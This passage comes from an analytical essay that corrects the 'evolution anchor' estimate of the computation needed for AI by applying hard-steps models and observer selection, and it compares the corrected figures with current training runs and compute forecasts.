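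Dolphins may be a poor test, though, because they have no hands, as Lineweaver acknowledges. Crows, elephants and octopuses can all handle tools. Blocking also depends on technology, so a species as intelligent as humans but unable to make tools might not block its rivals. We might expect to find such a species alive today if they evolved easily, so the fact that we know of none is modest evidence that the last step isn't easy, at least for animals without hands.

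Mills and colleagues think the gap between humans and other animals may be smaller than it looks. They cite a comparison of species that found some precursor in other animals for every higher mental ability. For example, wolves, dogs and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze. But a difference of degree can be hard to evolve, especially if several abilities have to improve together before any of them makes a larger brain worthwhile.

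### The stretch that repeated evolution covers

Shulman gives three interpretations of the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants, all of which fit the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor, or there may be a hard step between these animals and humans. The third possibility is that the ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend, in which case observer selection could explain why we descend from it.

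| Stretch of evolution | Known repeats | Could it have been extremely hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life to the first animals | Two ways of using light for energy; complex multicellular bodies in at least four groups besides animals | Yes, because life itself and complex cells each seem to have a single origin |
| First neurons | Possibly comb jellies | Yes, unless comb jellies evolved theirs separately |
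| Simple nervous systems to brains like those of crows and elephants | Octopuses, birds and several groups of mammals | Probably not, unless the shared ancestor was exceptional |
| Those brains to human-level intelligence | None | Yes |

The dates of evolution add a little information about the last row. If there were six hard steps and the last was our own arrival, the chance that any of the other five happened in the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.7 per cent. So our recent evolution probably included no more than one hard step, but one is enough to make p tiny. If anything like humans evolves on only one in 10^15 of the planets that have animals like crows, p can't be higher than 10^-15, even if animals like crows evolve on every planet with life.

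## Putting together a corrected estimate, and what it can be used for

If most planets with life never produce intelligence, the 10^40 organisms that have lived on Earth are only part of the search needed to produce it reliably. The size of the correction depends on p and on how the extra searching is organised. Repeating Earth's history on separate planets is wasteful because each planet starts from nothing, while a single longer search can build on what it has already found.

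### Many short searches or one long one

If 100 burglars each try a different house with five equally hard locks, together they are 100 times as likely as one burglar to get into a house within the hour. If all 100 work on the same door, and a lock stays open once anyone has opened it, each lock opens 100 times sooner on average. Their chance of getting in within the hour is then 100^5, or ten billion, times that of one burglar, as long as the chance is still small.

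An organism on one planet can't build on a hard step that happened on another, so each planet has to complete all the hard steps itself. If the extra searching is spread across separate planets, a 50% chance of success therefore takes about 0.69/p times as much searching as Earth did, as before. If it happens in one longer search, the T^n rule applies, so a search k times as long is k^n times as likely to complete n hard steps, and the correction is roughly p^(-1/n).

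To find the exact factor, suppose the steps are equally hard, each with an average waiting time t. The earlier formula gives p ≈ (T/t)^n / n!, so t ≈ T / (p × n!)^(1/n). If the planet stayed habitable forever, it would have an even chance of finishing all the steps after a time m × t, where m is 0.69 for one step and about n − 1/3 for several. Dividing by T gives

correction = c × p^(-1/n), where c = m / (n!)^(1/n).

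The factor c is 0.69 for one step, 1.8 for five and 2.1 for ten, and it never exceeds 2.72.

| p | Hard steps (n) | Correction with separate planets | Correction with one longer search | Organisms in the longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-20 | 1 | 7 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^59 |
| 10^-20 | 5 | 7 × 10^19 | 18,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10^-20 | 10 | 7 × 10^19 | 210 | 2 × 10^42 |
| 10^-1000 | 1 | 7 × 10^999 | 7 × 10^999 | 7 × 10^1039 |
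| 10^-1000 | 5 | 7 × 10^999 | 2 × 10^200 | 2 × 10^240 |
| 10^-1000 | 10 | 7 × 10^999 | 2 × 10^100 | 2 × 10^140 |

With a single hard step, a longer search has no advantage, because there is no partial progress to keep. With ten steps and p at 10^-20, a longer search needs only a few hundred times Earth's count. But no plausible number of steps makes the correction for Hard Intelligence manageable. Reducing it to a million would take about 180 equally hard steps, and the date of our appearance suggests there were a dozen or so at most.

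These corrections are also close to the smallest possible for each p and n, because they are calculated as if all the steps were equally hard. If p is 10^-20 and four of the five steps take an average of ten habitable periods each, the fifth must take about 8 × 10^13, and the correction rises from 18,000 to 6 × 10^13. We can't tell from the fossil record whether the steps were equally hard.

A larger population could also speed up the search, but probably less than proportionally, because much of the extra searching would repeat earlier finds or stay within separate species.

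### Checking Erdil's estimate

This reasoning comes from a 2022 discussion under Ege Erdil's post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Erdil had estimated that evolution used at most 10^45 FLOP, but thought observer selection might make that limit worthless because it would have to be divided by an unknown p. The AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, of Shulman and Bostrom) replied that many parallel searches are much less useful than one search that is longer by the same factor. Erdil agreed, but pointed out that in an infinite universe the number of failed planets has no limit, so even a very favourable rule might not keep the correction small.

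Erdil then used Hanson's model of expanding civilisations to estimate the size of the correction. If such civilisations start about a billion light years apart, there is roughly one in every cube a billion light years on a side. Erdil took that volume to contain 10^20 planets, so each planet has about a 10^-20 chance of producing one over 10 billion years. With ten hard steps, the odds become about even after 1,000 billion years, so the correction is a factor of 100.

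The figure of 10^20 planets is far too high. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2016) combines models of galaxy formation with data on which stars have planets. It estimates that the observable universe has about 5 × 10^20 rocky planets up to twice Earth's radius, 98 per cent of them around red dwarfs. The observable universe has a volume of about 400,000 cubic billion light years, so each cubic billion light years contains about 10^15 of these planets on average.

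The density of planets near us is higher than Zackrisson and colleagues' count implies, because they counted planets in distant galaxies as we see them, before many of those galaxies had formed most of their stars. For nearby galaxies, they give 1.4 rocky planets per solar mass of stars. A cubic billion light years of nearby space contains very roughly 10^16 solar masses of stars. It therefore has about 10^16 rocky planets, a ten-thousandth of Erdil's number.

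We can also check this against Hanson's own work. Hanson and colleagues expect each expanding civilisation to end up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. At their assumed average of 10^8 stars per galaxy, that is one civilisation for every 10^13 to 3 × 10^15 stars. Their range of 3 to 12 hard steps, with six in the middle, also differs from Erdil's ten.

| Chance of success per planet | Correction with 3 steps | With 6 steps | With 12 steps |
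|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-20 (Erdil) | 7 million | 4,100 | 100 |
| 10^-16 (planets in nearby space) | 320,000 | 880 | 47 |
| 10^-13 (Hanson and colleagues, upper end) | 32,000 | 280 | 27 |

The errors in Erdil's two inputs partly cancel out. A chance of 10^-16 and six equal steps give a correction factor of about 900, which would raise the required search from 10^40 organisms to about 10^43.

This number depends on all the assumptions of Hanson's model. It divides the number of civilisations that expand by the number of all planets, including lifeless ones. Counting the civilisations that don't expand, or leaving out the lifeless planets, would raise p and make the correction smaller. But if there are no expanding civilisations, an empty sky is compatible with any lower value of p, and the model puts no upper limit on the correction.

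Ahuja and Schmidt credit Erdil with a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to as much as 10^47. They don't show the calculation, but their footnotes give one expanding civilisation per 10^20 planets and a range of 3 to 12 hard steps. Dividing 20 orders of magnitude by three steps gives 6.7, so the figure probably comes from the low end of that range. With one civilisation per 10^16 planets instead, three steps give 5.5 orders of magnitude. "Up to six" is therefore reasonable within the model, provided the steps are equally hard.

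They also report Erdil's argument that no correction may be needed. If everything that matters for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, and hard steps are usually hundreds of millions of years apart, then none of it was a hard step. In the discussion, Erdil adds that a hard step between apes and humans would imply about 100 hard steps in total, because that transition happened so quickly.

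This confuses how long the change took with how long it took to begin. Someone who wins the lottery after buying a ticket every week for twenty years wins in a single evening, but that doesn't make winning easy. In the hard-steps model, the wait for the last step began when the previous step was complete, perhaps hundreds of millions of years ago. So, as Shulman and Bostrom say, our recent split from chimpanzees still leaves room for one hard step.

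### When more searching doesn't help

The formula assumes that every failure would have become a success with enough time. Several kinds of failure would not.

Early dead ends are one kind of obstacle that extra time cannot overcome. In the trap Shulman and Bostrom describe, an unpromising first nervous system shuts out better ones. A planet caught in it would still be stuck after a trillion years, so the only remedy is to start again. Extra time does not help with Hanson and colleagues' try-once steps either, so these steps add nothing to the exponent in the T^n rule.

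Dinosaurs may have been a milder trap, if they kept mammals small until an asteroid killed most dinosaurs 66 million years ago. In that case, the intelligence of crows and elephants depended partly on the same accident as ours, so it is slightly weaker evidence that large brains evolve easily.

Catastrophes can also undo a hard step by killing all the organisms that carry it. If that happened to a particular step once every billion years on average, only about one planet in 150 would keep the step for five billion years. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that realistic catastrophes hardly change conclusions about Earth, because a longer history also brings more chances of success. Over a long enough time, though, the losses grow faster than the chances. A search lasting trillions of years would need protection from disasters, and a computer simulation could provide it by saving its progress.

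Luck in geology or in a planet's orbit, however, doesn't count as search. If intelligence is rare only because oxygen rarely builds up in a planet's air, then evolution on oxygen-poor worlds was not a failed search for intelligence. Those worlds raise the number of planets needed for each success, but an engineer can set the oxygen level in a simulation. If Mills and colleagues are right that the environment set the pace of evolution, most of the correction may reflect this kind of luck rather than extra search.

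Extra time might raise the chance of a few steps by more than the formula allows. Hanson and colleagues imagine a step that needs a species with the right kind of eye, hand, leg and stomach all at once. If the variety of each part grows steadily and species combine the parts at random, the chance of success rises with the fourth power of time, so this single event would count as four hard steps.

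The table uses the same p, 10^-16, throughout and changes only the reasons planets fail. It gives the effort needed by someone who can choose a suitable planet and run a single search for as long as they like.

| Why planets with life fail | Correction | Organisms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad geology or a bad orbit | about 1 | 10^40 |
| Geology stops all but one in 10^10, and six equal hard steps account for the rest | 19 | 2 × 10^41 |
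| Six equal hard steps | 880 | 9 × 10^42 |
| Six hard steps, five of them with waits of only ten habitable periods | 10^8 | 10^48 |
| Dead ends stop all but one in 10^8, and six equal hard steps account for the rest | 6 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^49 |
| One hard step, or dead ends alone | 7 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^55 |

Even if astronomers measured p exactly, the amount of search required would still be uncertain by almost 16 orders of magnitude. We would also need to know what went wrong on the other planets.

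### The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence have used estimates like these to judge whether engineers can build minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people should be able to produce human intelligence before long, since evolution produced it without foresight. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people built aeroplanes.

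The comparison works better for flight than for intelligence, because our existence did not require flight or sonar. Human brains still prove that a physical system can be intelligent, even if p is 10^-1000. Observer selection weakens only the inference that such a system is easy to find.

*Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, reproduces Shulman and Bostrom's step-by-step version of the argument:

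1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it was not very hard for evolution to do.
3. If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth.

The second is the claim that p is not tiny. They conclude that SIA supports it strongly and SSA moderately at best. The evidence is weakest for the last stretch, from clever animals to humans.

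The third premise needs support from outside biology. Evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, and engineers have neither, so they would need to be much better searchers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone confident enough in engineers' ingenuity could expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary argument.

A second version of the argument relies on computing power instead of ingenuity, on the grounds that engineers will soon be able to run a simulated evolution as powerful as the real one. Shulman and Bostrom doubt this even if the second premise is true, since it might require reducing the computation needed for a direct simulation by thirty orders of magnitude. If the second premise is false, the computation also has to include the evolutionary searches that failed.

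Cotra makes a more careful claim with her evolution anchor. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treats the brain as a proof of concept and doesn't assume that anyone will replay evolution. But her total is a cautious upper estimate only if one Earth's worth of computation would usually have been enough.

### Which steps an engineer would have to repeat

An engineer can skip many of the hard steps on the usual lists. Three of the six that Carter proposed (the origin of life, photosynthesis and complex cells) solve problems that a computer with a power supply doesn't have. Another is sexual reproduction, and a programmer can imitate its mixing of genes with a few lines of code. The remaining two are large animals and human civilisation.

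If nearly all the luck was in the early steps, the estimate for an engineer needs almost no correction. One participant in the 2022 discussion had heard a version of this argument in person, that neurons may have been hard to evolve, but once they existed, evolution "got lucky" several times, in octopuses, birds and humans. Erdil accepted that the luck might all have been in a step such as the origin of life, which AI research has in effect already passed.

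One reservation is that, if Baum is right about the early organisation of the genome, an engineer might have to find a substitute for it. Another is that early neurons may contain some design feature that was very hard to find. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons predict the behaviour of real ones impressively well, but the models could still leave out something subtle that matters.

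If the steps were equally hard, the estimate remains large even without the early ones. With six equal steps and p again at 10^-16, each step has an average wait of about 155 habitable periods. Evolution would need about 107 habitable periods, or nearly 600 billion years of animal life, to have an even chance of completing just the last step. Cotra's nematodes together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so the total is about 2 × 10^44 FLOP, or 2,000 times her anchor.

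The early steps don't affect this total, because they involved no neurons and Cotra never counted them. An engineer who skips them saves an enormous number of cells but hardly any neural computation. If the last step alone made p as low as 10^-16, the corrected anchor would be around 10^57 FLOP.

### What trained AI systems add

Engineers have not tried to replay evolution on this scale. They train neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers, by making many small changes that improve performance. The largest published estimates for a single training run are near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although companies now keep many such figures secret. Cotra's anchor, before any correction, is 2 × 10^14 times larger.

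These systems already do much of what people once thought required human intelligence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best models have reached that limit.

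The success of training is a new kind of evidence about the search, because our existence did not guarantee it. If designs in general were as rare and poorly connected as Hard Intelligence implies, training should have stalled early, since it is a form of hill climbing. Instead, as Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), performance has mostly continued to improve predictably as developers used more computation.

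But the training runs used text written by people, whose brains came from the search we are trying to measure. By Cotra's figures, the roughly 10^11 people ever born could have done about 10^35 FLOP of thinking in 32 years each, hundreds of millions of times more than the largest training run. Some small part of that thinking went into the text. People also designed the networks and training methods, and discarded the designs that failed.

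So the gap between 5 × 10^26 and 10^41 doesn't measure how much more efficient engineers are than natural selection. A student who learns calculus in a year has not outperformed Newton, because somebody had already found the answer. AI training shows that a fairly smooth path leads a long way when it starts from human knowledge, but not that blind evolution would often find a similar path from a worm's nervous system.

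In the 2022 discussion, one commenter argued that the success of deep learning had made the evolution anchor so implausible that it deserved no weight. Erdil replied that the anchor was an upper limit, not a best guess, and that training computation growing by six or seven orders of magnitude over ten years did not rule out a requirement near 10^40 FLOP. The reply is logically sound, but the case for needing that much computation has weakened as systems trained with far less have improved.

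Alexander reviews how Cotra's whole forecast has fared, and finds that her main error had nothing to do with evolution. She and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data put the growth at 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of 30. An analyst who put the newer numbers into Davidson's model found that its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander also thinks that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so that using only the computation of a human brain would have given nearly the same forecast. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's upper limit, not Cotra's 10^41.)

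If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, each order of magnitude takes about a year. Starting from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020, it would reach 10^41 in about 2038. Raising the target to 2 × 10^44 would add about three years, and raising it to 10^57 would add about sixteen. These dates illustrate how much the correction matters and are not forecasts, since growth may well not continue at that rate for so long.

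The correction matters even less to a forecast that gives the anchor little weight. Cotra gave it 10 per cent, and Ahuja and Schmidt report that another researcher, Marius Hobbhahn, would cut this to 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. The anchor is more useful to someone who has no idea how much computation is needed and wants a range over which to spread their uncertainty. If they spread it evenly across the orders of magnitude from today's largest training runs to 10^41 FLOP, each gets about 7 per cent. With an upper limit of 2 × 10^44, each gets about 6 per cent, and with 10^57, about 3 per cent. A correction of 16 orders of magnitude therefore only halves the probability of success at each of the next few. If p could be arbitrarily small, however, evolution can't provide an upper limit for the range.
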